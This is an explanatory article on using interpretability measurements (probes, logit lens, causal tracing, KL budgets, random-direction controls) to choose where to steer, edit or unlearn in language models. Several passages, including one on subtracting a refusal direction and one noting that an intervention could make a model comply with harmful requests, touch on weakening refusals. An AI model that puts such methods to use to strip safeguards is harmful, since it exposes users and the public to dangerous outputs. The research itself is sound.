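# Using interpretability measurements to decide where to intervene on a language model

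## Interventions, internal measurements and what "safe" means

A large language model produces text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training. A developer who dislikes some behaviour of the finished model can rewrite its instructions or train it further. A third option is an intervention, which means deliberately changing the weights, or the numbers the model computes while it runs, to change its behaviour. Interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, provides measurements that can help developers choose where and how to intervene.

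Whether those measurements help has to be tested. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should judge its findings by the decisions they make possible, and its criteria include a targeted effect that leaves other capabilities intact. Many methods do not meet this last criterion. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used four interpretability tools to control what models write, and the interventions often made the text less coherent and did worse than a plain prompt.

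A language model might make up an author when a user asks who wrote a novel that does not exist. Its developer wants it to say "I don't know" more often when it lacks the answer, while still answering the questions it can. Researchers call declining to answer "abstention", and several groups have tried to increase it by intervening on the model's internals.

### How a transformer builds up its residual stream

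Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each with an embedding, a list of numbers. In Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, each list has 2,560 numbers and the stack has 36 layers.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at the final question mark can take up the title of the novel. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the stream and leave the earlier contents in place. After layer ℓ, the vector at a given position is therefore

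h(ℓ) = embedding + all attention and MLP outputs up to and including layer ℓ.

This vector, at one layer and one token position, is an activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory in which different parts of the network store and retrieve information. After the last layer, the output layer turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

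Because the stream is a sum, anyone who can run the model's code can add a term to it, and the later layers will process the result like any other vector. The same property makes side effects likely, because the vector at the question mark also holds whatever else the earlier layers have computed about the text, and every later layer reads from it.

### What each kind of intervention changes

Weight editing changes the stored numbers themselves. The edit acts on every input from then on, until someone restores the old weights.

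Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights: h′ = h + a·v, where v is a vector of length one and a sets the strength of the steering. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built such a direction for questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented novel. They took questions about real things, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and replaced only the name with a fictional one. They then computed the average activation at the last token for the fictional names across 64 such pairs and subtracted the average for the real ones. This mean difference is a common choice of steering direction. Adding it in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less.

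Ablation removes a component, a feature or a direction. A developer ablates a unit direction v from an activation h by subtracting the part of h that lies along v, which gives h′ = h − (v·h)v. If the model then stopped abstaining on invented titles, its abstention would seem to depend on that direction.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher could store the last-token activation from a question about a real novel, then run the same question about an invented novel and overwrite its last-token activation with the stored one. If the model now names an author, the copied activation carried information that affects whether the model answers or abstains. Patching requires a matched second input, which a deployed system rarely has, so it is mostly an experiment done before the real intervention.

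### Site, direction, strength and timing

An intervention involves four choices, and a measurement that helps with one of them may be useless for another.

The site of an intervention is the layer, token position, component or feature where it acts. Itai and colleagues steered at every layer of Qwen3-4B. Steering in the early layers often made the text degenerate into repetition, and the useful effects clustered in the middle layers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Gemma 3 27B, where the effect on abstention peaked at layer 31.

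The choice of direction determines what an intervention is meant to change, and studies of abstention have used quite different directions. Kumaran's group contrasted trials in which the model was more confident in its best answer, relative to abstaining, with trials in which it was less confident. Steering along the resulting direction moved the abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, contrasted questions for which a model gave no correct answer in six attempts with questions for which it gave at least one. The models already abstained on most of the first group (68 to 92%, depending on the model). Their "unknown" direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will get right, which is a little different from separating what it doesn't know from what it knows. A direction's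 label is a hypothesis about what the direction represents. The direction that best detects a concept also may not be the one that best changes it.

Intervention strength is hard to compare across models because the scale of their activations differs greatly. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the typical length of the residual-stream vector was about 10 in a LLaMA model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore set the strength as a fraction of the vector's length. Too strong an intervention can ruin the output. Itai and colleagues saw their clearest effects at a strength of 16, but at 32 more than a tenth of the responses collapsed.

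A large push can also change behaviour mainly because it sets a feature to values that the model never produces by itself. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied a feature that responds to unfamiliar names. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features out of thousands. Steering with it at about twice the length of the residual-stream vector raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. They then edited only the last token of the name. Setting the feature near the top of the range it takes on ordinary text changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Pushing it far beyond that range at the same token added 12 points.

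Timing is the choice of when the intervention is active. A weight edit is always on. Steering can be applied to the prompt, the answer or both, and a developer can switch it on for only some requests. A gate does this automatically by applying the intervention when an internal signal crosses a threshold. Gating is appealing for abstention because the intervention would not affect questions the model can answer. However, it requires a signal that distinguishes these questions from ones the model can't answer, and a defensible threshold.

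### What the internal measurements measure

Legibility is how well a measuring tool can reveal what a part of the model represents or does. No single number captures it. The usual tools each measure a different aspect, and only some involve changing the model.

| Measure | What it captures | Observes or changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Whether a simple classifier can detect a concept from an activation | Observes |
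| Logit lens | Which tokens the output layer would favour at this point in the stack | Observes |
| SAE reconstruction error | How much of an activation the features fail to reproduce | Observes |
| Rating of a feature description | How well a written label fits the texts that activate a feature | Observes |
| Effect of patching | How far behaviour moves when an activation comes from another run | Changes |
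| Effect of ablation | How far behaviour moves when a component, feature or direction is gone | Changes |

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a concept or predict a behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí liken it to a thermometer because it takes a reading without changing the model. Researchers often report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A high score shows that the information is present in the activation, but not whether any later layer uses it.

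The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Bhalla and colleagues point out that it needs no training data. It works naturally for concepts that correspond to a word, but it is less suited to the abstention problem, because no single token means "this novel does not exist". A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a learned linear transformation to the activation.

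Two separate measures apply to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The first, reconstruction error, is the gap between the original activation and the sum of features that replaces it. It indicates how much the SAE misses, but not whether the features are useful for control. If a developer edits a feature and writes the reconstruction back into the model, the error goes in along with the edit. The second measure is a rater's score of how well each feature's description fits. SAE features don't come with descriptions, so people or another language model must write them after training. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the high error rate of this labelling is one reason SAEs did worse than the lenses in their tests. A feature labelled "unknown entity" may respond to something narrower, such as unusual spelling.

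Patching and ablation give causal evidence, because the experimenter changes an internal quantity and observes the behaviour. But Che and Li note that when several components carry the same information, removing one can leave the behaviour intact. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would then wrongly dismiss that component. Each result is also evidence only about the particular edit tested, and copying a whole activation is a different edit from copying the value of one feature inside it.

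### A working definition of a safe intervention

"Safe" can mean many things, but four testable properties cover most of what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to intervene on a model: the intervention has the intended effect, its side effects stay within a stated bound, its effect is predictable, and someone can undo it.

An unhelpful model should not be able to score well on the measure of the intended effect. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything, for example, abstains on every question about an invented novel. Itai and colleagues therefore report two rates, abstention on questions that call for it and over-abstention on questions the model should answer. In some layers, steering toward abstention raised both. Sadeghi and Becker tested three models on 4,000 factual questions and separated the questions each model had answered correctly from its uncertain errors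 and its confident errors. An error was uncertain if the model repeated the wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it did so in at least four. The table gives the increase in abstention, in percentage points, after steering toward "unknown".

| Questions | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
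| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The intervention works mainly where the model was already uncertain. It changes few of the confident errors, which are the most likely to mislead a user. In LLaMA, it changes correct answers at a slightly higher rate than confident wrong ones.

A side effect is any change to behaviour other than the one the intervention targets. The lost correct answers are the most obvious kind, but an intervention can also affect less closely related behaviour. Itai and colleagues also built a direction for refusing harmful requests, and subtracting it caused the model to invent an actress for a fictional character it had previously failed to recognise. The influence also runs the other way, so a developer who reduces excessive "I don't know" answers may weaken refusals of dangerous requests. To limit such effects, developers have to decide in advance what must stay the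 same and how much loss is tolerable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, does this with three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. He picks the available strength with the largest behavioural gain that keeps the plausible loss on each test under 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

Predictability means that a developer can use earlier measurements to predict what an intervention will do on new inputs. Raj tests this by freezing the chosen intervention and running it on data not used to choose it. Across four models and seven behaviours, the gains on the new data closely tracked the earlier ones (a rank correlation of 0.945). Staying within the limit was harder. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the frozen interventions both kept their gain and stayed within the limit on new data; with a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Some of them also damaged abilities that the three tests do not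 cover.

The last property, reversibility, favours steering because it leaves the weights unchanged. Turning steering off restores the original model for the next request. A weight edit can be reversed if the developer has kept the old weights. Neither reversal changes text the model has already produced, so a steered sentence early in a conversation continues to influence later answers. Within a single pass through the layers, the window for undoing steering can be short. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), subtracting the added vector early eliminated its effect on the task, but the effect remained when the vector was subtracted late.

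None of the four properties concerns the intervention's goal, so an intervention that reliably made a model comply with harmful requests and changed nothing else could have all four.

### KL divergence as a side-effect budget

Testing every other behaviour after every candidate intervention is expensive, so researchers often use a general measure of disturbance. They take a set of sentences that have nothing to do with the target, record the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the intervention, and compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

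KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Σ p₀(t) · ln( p₀(t) / p₁(t) ),

where p₀(t) is the original probability of token t, p₁(t) is its probability under the intervention, and the sum runs over all tokens. The average over the sentences is the side-effect score, in units called nats. Zero means that the predictions on those sentences are unchanged. A developer can fix a value in advance as a budget and compare candidate directions at that value, so that none of them looks better merely because it pushes harder.

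In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) used such a limit when steering a small Qwen model to follow evidence in its prompt that contradicted what it had memorised. They took their limit, a divergence of 0.1 nats, from earlier work on refusal. At a steering strength of 20, the divergence was 0.076 and the intervention passed. At 30, it was 0.170 and the intervention failed, although it recovered slightly more of the improvement that training achieves (40%, against 35% at strength 20). Because an average can hide losses, they also counted individual questions. At the permitted strength, steering helped 10.2% of them and hurt none.

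Budgets vary widely between studies. Sadeghi and Becker used divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003 nats for truthfulness and sentiment, roughly one-fiftieth of the 0.1 limit. If a model is evenly split between two next words, a divergence of 0.002 shifts the probabilities from 50–50 to about 53–47, and a divergence of 0.1 shifts them to roughly 71–29. The procedures also differ in the text they use and the number of tokens they follow, so a figure from one paper cannot be used directly as the limit in another.

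The measure also captures only part of an intervention's effect. Sadeghi and Becker's version covers only the next token on 200 encyclopedia sentences, and they warn that equal divergence on those sentences may not mean equal disruption on the task itself. Averaging can also hide a large change, since a mean of 0.002 over 200 sentences is compatible with no change on 199 of them and a shift from 50–50 to 87–13 on the last. The score also doesn't show which behaviour has changed. To measure that, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at a time and records how each of the others responds. For SAE features, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) keeps the KL average but also divides it by the size of the steering effect, which gives the disturbance per unit of effect.

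### Random-direction controls

Pushing a model in any direction disturbs it somewhat, which may make it abstain more often for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The standard check is to repeat the experiment with a random direction. In the abstention study by Sadeghi and Becker, a random push with the same KL divergence raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, against 44, 30 and 18 for the chosen direction. Most of the increase was therefore specific to the chosen direction, but in Qwen a random push produced almost a third as much.

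For a fair comparison, both pushes should change the model's predictions by the same amount. Many studies instead give the two vectors the same length, and *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains why this can mislead. For a small push of strength c along v, the divergence between the model's original and altered predictions is approximately ½c²·vᵀFv, where the Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can differ greatly in vᵀFv. *SteerCheck* therefore adjusts the strength of every direction until its divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11.

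Even a well-matched random direction is a weak control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every random vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction being tested, so the control rules out only the possibility that any push would work. When Luo and colleagues tested a direction against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they added two harder families of controls to the purely random one. One consists of random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. For the other, they rebuilt the steering direction from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. The real direction scored 4.23. The 95th percentile score was 2.35 for the purely random directions, 3.84 for those within the eight dimensions and 4.12 for the swapped ones. Four of the 320 swapped directions beat the real one,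 which was enough for it to fail their strict test against that family.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* steered two models toward a task and found a similar problem by using structured controls. In Llama, the intended direction had an effect of 0.82, and none of four alternatives exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the intended direction had an effect of 0.54, but three directions built by comparable methods all exceeded 0.6. Comparing the intended direction only with a random one, which scored 0.18, would have made the steering look successful.

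A random direction is not always harmless either. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), strong steering along a random direction lowered the study's measure of social events by 7 to 8 percentage points compared with no steering, so it is useful to report results for the unsteered model as well as the control. Results from a single random direction are also weak evidence about random directions in general. The swapped-label directions have the opposite weakness, because they can be too similar to the real one. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.8. A steering direction that does worse than this kind of control may therefore only have done worse than a near copy of itself.

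## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" gets the city from its weights, since the prompt does not contain it. A developer who wants to change or remove that fact has to choose which weights to edit. The obvious plan is to find where the model stores the fact, which researchers call localisation, and edit it there. Several groups have tested whether localisation leads to better edits.

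### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
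3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token, with its stored clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

The score of that activation is the probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" | noise, one activation restored) − P("Seattle" | noise).

Repeating the restored run for every layer and token maps where the model carries the fact. Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers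 look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### How tracing led to ROME

Meng and colleagues then built an editing method on this picture, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table, in which a vector k that represents the subject goes in and a vector v that represents facts about it comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the subject's vector k*, averaged over many short random openings. It then searches for an output v* that makes the whole model answer "Paris", with a KL penalty that discourages other changes to what the model predicts about the Space Needle. Finally, it changes the matrix so that k* produces v*:

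W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Here C summarises the input vectors from ordinary Wikipedia text, and Λ is the vector that makes W′k* equal v*. Of all the matrices that meet this condition, W′ changes the outputs for other inputs the least, measured by squared error.

Meng and colleagues used averaged tracing results to choose which layer to edit. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the default is layer 6. The edits worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. The edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on practically all of the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not change, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens.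 Average success peaked in the middle layers at the subject's last token, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

### Tracing does not predict which edits succeed

An average over many facts can hide differences between them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits. If a fact's location mattered for editing, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts that trace to layer 6 than for facts that trace to layer 17.

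The group used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine layers. They measured edit success as the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved, and the tracing effect as the fraction of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers. The correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

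That comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Follow-up experiments tested ROME, MEMIT (which spreads its edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of one layer or five on each of five editing problems: inserting a false fact, restoring the answer the model gave under noise, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, and forcing the right answer from a noisy subject. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these experiments, which left much more unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2%. The relationship between tracing and editing success was strongest when the model was fine-tuned to answer correctly from a noisy subject, which is nearly the tracing procedure itself.

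Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored edits on paraphrases or on neighbouring facts. Tracing therefore did not predict how well an edit would generalise or how it would affect similar subjects. The evidence covers short English statements in two models with at most 6 billion weights.

### Why a site that carries a fact may not be the best one to overwrite

Tracing tests whether restoring one clean activation is enough to bring back an answer that noise has removed. Editing is a different task, because an edit has to produce a new answer while the rest of the model continues to supply the old one.

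The residual stream makes it possible to edit a fact at many layers. A vector added at layer 6 can outweigh what layer 17 adds later, and an edit at layer 20 can outweigh what is already there. ROME searches for v* with all the later layers running, so the search accounts for their contributions. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. But they also point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the point at which information enters the stream should matter.

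The traced location also depends on how the fact is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three sentences expressed it. A useful edit has to work for all three, so tracing doesn't identify a single layer to edit.

Averaged tracing can still identify a reasonable region. ROME used it to choose MLPs and the subject's last token, and edits do work better there on average. But even averages are not dependable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between trace strength and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in layers with weak traces. A developer can only find out which case applies by trying edits at different layers,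 and those trials already show which layer is best.

Some editing methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select six adjacent layers in each model, and reports that instruction tuning moved the tracing peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14. Other methods have replaced tracing. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), for example, selects layers using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in each weight. The choice of layers can make little difference to the result. In a test on Gemma 3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that layers chosen by tracing scored less than half a percentage point higher than the last three layers on the three standard measures of edit quality.

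### Localising the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem arises because tracing scores components by their effect on the final answer. This can favour late components that turn a recalled fact into a word. Editing those may leave the fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question can still retrieve it. The group instead looked for what they call the fact-lookup mechanism, the earlier MLPs that add the fact to the stream.

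They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on two datasets. The first links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to detect an athlete's sport and selected the layers where probe accuracy rose sharply, roughly layers 2 to 8. The second, CounterFact, has answers too varied for such probes, so they used patching to find the components that write the answer to the output, and then the MLPs that supply those components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts and compared the results with fine-tuning parts chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching (a fast approximation of activation patching), random components, all MLPs, and the whole model.

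Most edits looked equally good on the prompts used for training, but they differed when the group asked the same questions in multiple-choice form. For edits that assigned athletes a new sport, the model chose the new answer more often with the fact lookup selection than with the others, by more than 40 percentage points. The table shows a related experiment in unlearning, or removing knowledge from a trained model, where the model was supposed to forget which athletes play basketball. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge.

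| Weights updated | Still answers correctly (%) | Same, multiple choice (%) | Other athletes correct (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The advantage over causal tracing is very large, but updating the whole model comes fairly close. The differences in side effects are small, including on CounterFact, where the other selections altered neighbouring facts only slightly more often.

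To test whether the original facts could be recovered, Guo and colleagues also retrained edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the original information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. However, the unlocalised and random baselines were competitive with fact lookup. On CounterFact, no more than 7% returned after any method's edits, so the results did not distinguish between the methods.

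These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Both groups found causal tracing to be a poor guide, and Hase's regressions also show that some layers are better than others. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it, while Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts. The two groups also defined success differently, since Hase and colleagues did not test multiple-choice questions or retraining. The editing method matters too. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that ROME loses only a little performance without localisation, whereas a method that edits individual neurons does worse when the neurons are chosen at random.

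### Tests in which the storage site is known

A failed edit in an ordinary model is hard to interpret because nobody knows where the fact was stored. Two groups avoided this problem by planting facts in weights they had chosen. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) selected a random 10% of the output vectors in a model's MLPs and trained only those on facts about invented authors. They then tried to remove the facts by updating either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. Across two models and four unlearning methods, updating the vectors that held the facts gave no significant advantage in the trade-off between forgetting and retention (all p-values were above 0.3). In ordinary fine-tuned models, three existing localisation methods all had a worse overall trade-off than random selection.

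Lee and colleagues judged forgetting by the model's outputs and did not retrain it to see whether the facts returned. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) included a retraining test. They planted personal details of invented people in known weights of two OLMo models and measured how well each unlearning method's changes picked out those weights. The best existing method, SimNPO, had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. It still suppressed email addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the location and had an AUROC of 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the oracle model leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant for phone and driver's licence numbers. The two methods use different training objectives, so location is not the only possible explanation for the oracle's advantage on email addresses.

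The location of an edit thus seems to matter little for stopping a model from giving an answer, but perhaps more for keeping the answer from coming back. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also supports this. It found that existing methods barely changed the weight vectors that encode a concept, while ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks. But in image classifiers, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) found forgotten classes equally recoverable whether updates were limited to weights chosen by gradients, limited to weights chosen at random, or not limited.

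Combining several measurements may work better than tracing alone. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models that process both images and text forget particular people. After tracing, they copied weights from a model that knew these people into one that did not, to check whether the traced layers store the information or only pass it on. Copying only the MLP weights produced about 80% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights produced 58%. They then applied the same forgetting objective to different parts of a Qwen model.

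| Layers updated | Correct about people to forget (%) | Correct about other people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| MLPs with the strongest traces | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLPs with middling traces | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLPs with the weakest traces | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLPs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention with the strongest traces | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Among MLPs, the layers identified by tracing were the only ones where training could cause substantial forgetting without ruining the model. Choosing the wrong layers was harmful here partly because the training included no examples of what to keep. Tracing also gave strong results for attention, but updating attention achieved little, so a developer who relied on tracing alone could have chosen the wrong component.

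The side effects of an edit may depend as much on what else uses a site as on what the site stores. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text but varied how separately they represented biology and everything else. They then made each model forget biology. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the most separate representations lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separate one under two unlearning methods. Under a third method, the advantage was only about 1.3-fold, and the error bars overlapped. The data and unlearning methods were identical across models, so neither can explain the difference, but the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models.

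## Choosing the layer for activation steering

A developer who steers a model has to choose a layer, and trying them all is slow because each trial involves generating text and scoring it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 110 runs per behaviour to test 22 layers at five strengths. Many developers skip the search and steer at a layer near the middle of the model. Several papers from 2026 offer a faster guide, a score that ranks the layers before any steering.

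### Why the layer changes the result

A vector added to the residual stream can affect the output in two ways. Later layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so part of the vector reaches the output layer directly and raises the logits of the tokens it points towards. Those layers also take the vector as input, and they may amplify it, cancel it or compute something new from it. A vector added early passes through many layers that can change its effect, whereas one added near the end acts mostly on the logits directly.

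Changing the layer usually changes the steering vector too, because developers normally compute a separate mean difference at each layer. Steering towards refusal at layer 10 and at layer 20 therefore means adding two different vectors, even though they have the same label.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, steered Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages, by adding the mean activation difference between harmful and harmless requests once at layer 10. According to the logit lens, this raised the log-probability of a refusal token by 1.70 at layer 10 but by only 0.62 at layer 14, and at the output the value was 1.31 lower than without steering. When they repeated the addition at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with and only 4% of harmless ones. The refusal rate on harmful requests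 also depended strongly on the layer. In a sweep at one steering strength, it was 93% at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a set of three measurements called the Linear Accessibility Profile. It applies to tasks in which every prompt has a single correct next token, such as "7" after "2 + 5 =". The profile records three numbers for each layer ℓ:

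- Logit-lens accuracy, A_lin(ℓ), is the share of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest score when the model's output layer reads the activation at layer ℓ.
- The probe gap, Δ(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ), compares this with a more powerful reading. A small neural network, trained on 80% of the prompts, corrects the activation before the output layer reads it, and A_mlp is the accuracy after that correction. A large gap means that the layer holds the answer in a form the output layer cannot yet read.
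- Perturbation sensitivity, λ(ℓ), is the average of ‖f(h + αε) − f(h)‖ / α over ten random directions ε. Here f is the rest of the model, from layer ℓ to the logits, and α is 1% of the length of the activation h. A high value means that even a small random push changes the output a lot.

The two accuracies define three regimes.

| A_mlp | A_lin | Prediction for this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not represent the answer yet, so no steering method works |
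| High | Low | The answer is present but the output layer cannot read it, so mean-difference steering fails and a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | Mean-difference steering works |

The measurement does not fully support the first prediction. A low A_mlp shows that one small network could not find the answer, but steering at an early layer might still influence the later layers that compute it. Billa also did not test the suggestion about nonlinear methods in the second regime. High sensitivity (λ) is a separate warning sign. Across five tasks in Gemma-2-2B, steering had less effect at layers with a higher λ (rank correlation of −0.71).

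In Gemma-2-2B, logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 on all five tasks and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The more powerful reading succeeded much earlier: at layer 5, it recovered the next item for 91% of prompts on sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". The middle of the model therefore falls in the second regime for these tasks, which would explain why steering there does nothing.

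Billa's explanation for the link between accuracy and steering starts from an approximation. Let C(h) be the logits the output layer produces when it reads h directly. Adding a vector d then gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d),

so steering helps if C(d) gives the target token a high score. Logit-lens accuracy indicates how well the concept lines up with the output layer at that point in the stack. This argument covers only the direct route to the output and leaves out whatever the later layers do in response.

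Billa built 25 sets of prompts with the same structure, each with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid. Billa then added the mean difference to prompts with the other answer and recorded how far the probability of the target answer rose. In five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-8B, the rank correlation between a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91, across 24 of these concepts (23 in some models). Accuracy in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights predicted the steering effect in Llama-8B almost as well (0.85), so a developer could screen concepts on a smaller model first.

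### Picking a layer for arithmetic

Suppose a developer wants to push Gemma-2-2B towards answering "9" to sums with a different answer. The model has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. Billa measured logit-lens accuracy at each layer on 831 arithmetic prompts and found that it was zero up to layer 19. The remaining layers scored as follows.

| Layer | Logit-lens accuracy | Probe gap | Perturbation sensitivity |
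|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.895 | 880 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.611 | 807 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.359 | 699 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.200 | 583 |
| 24 | 0.643 | 0.238 | 415 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.277 | 1,469 |

Layer 23 has the highest accuracy, 0.686, and the smallest probe gap. Its accuracy is well above 0.1, the level at which Billa considers steering likely to work. Layer 24 is a close second and reacts less to random noise. The last layer is a poor candidate, partly because it is by far the most sensitive to noise. It also had the highest logit-lens accuracy on a geography task, but steering there achieved 0.1% of the best possible effect. The method works on geography only if the developer excludes the last layer beforehand.

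The middle-layer heuristic would give layer 13, where logit-lens accuracy is zero. Steering at layer 23 raised the probability of "9" by 23.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 at layer 13.

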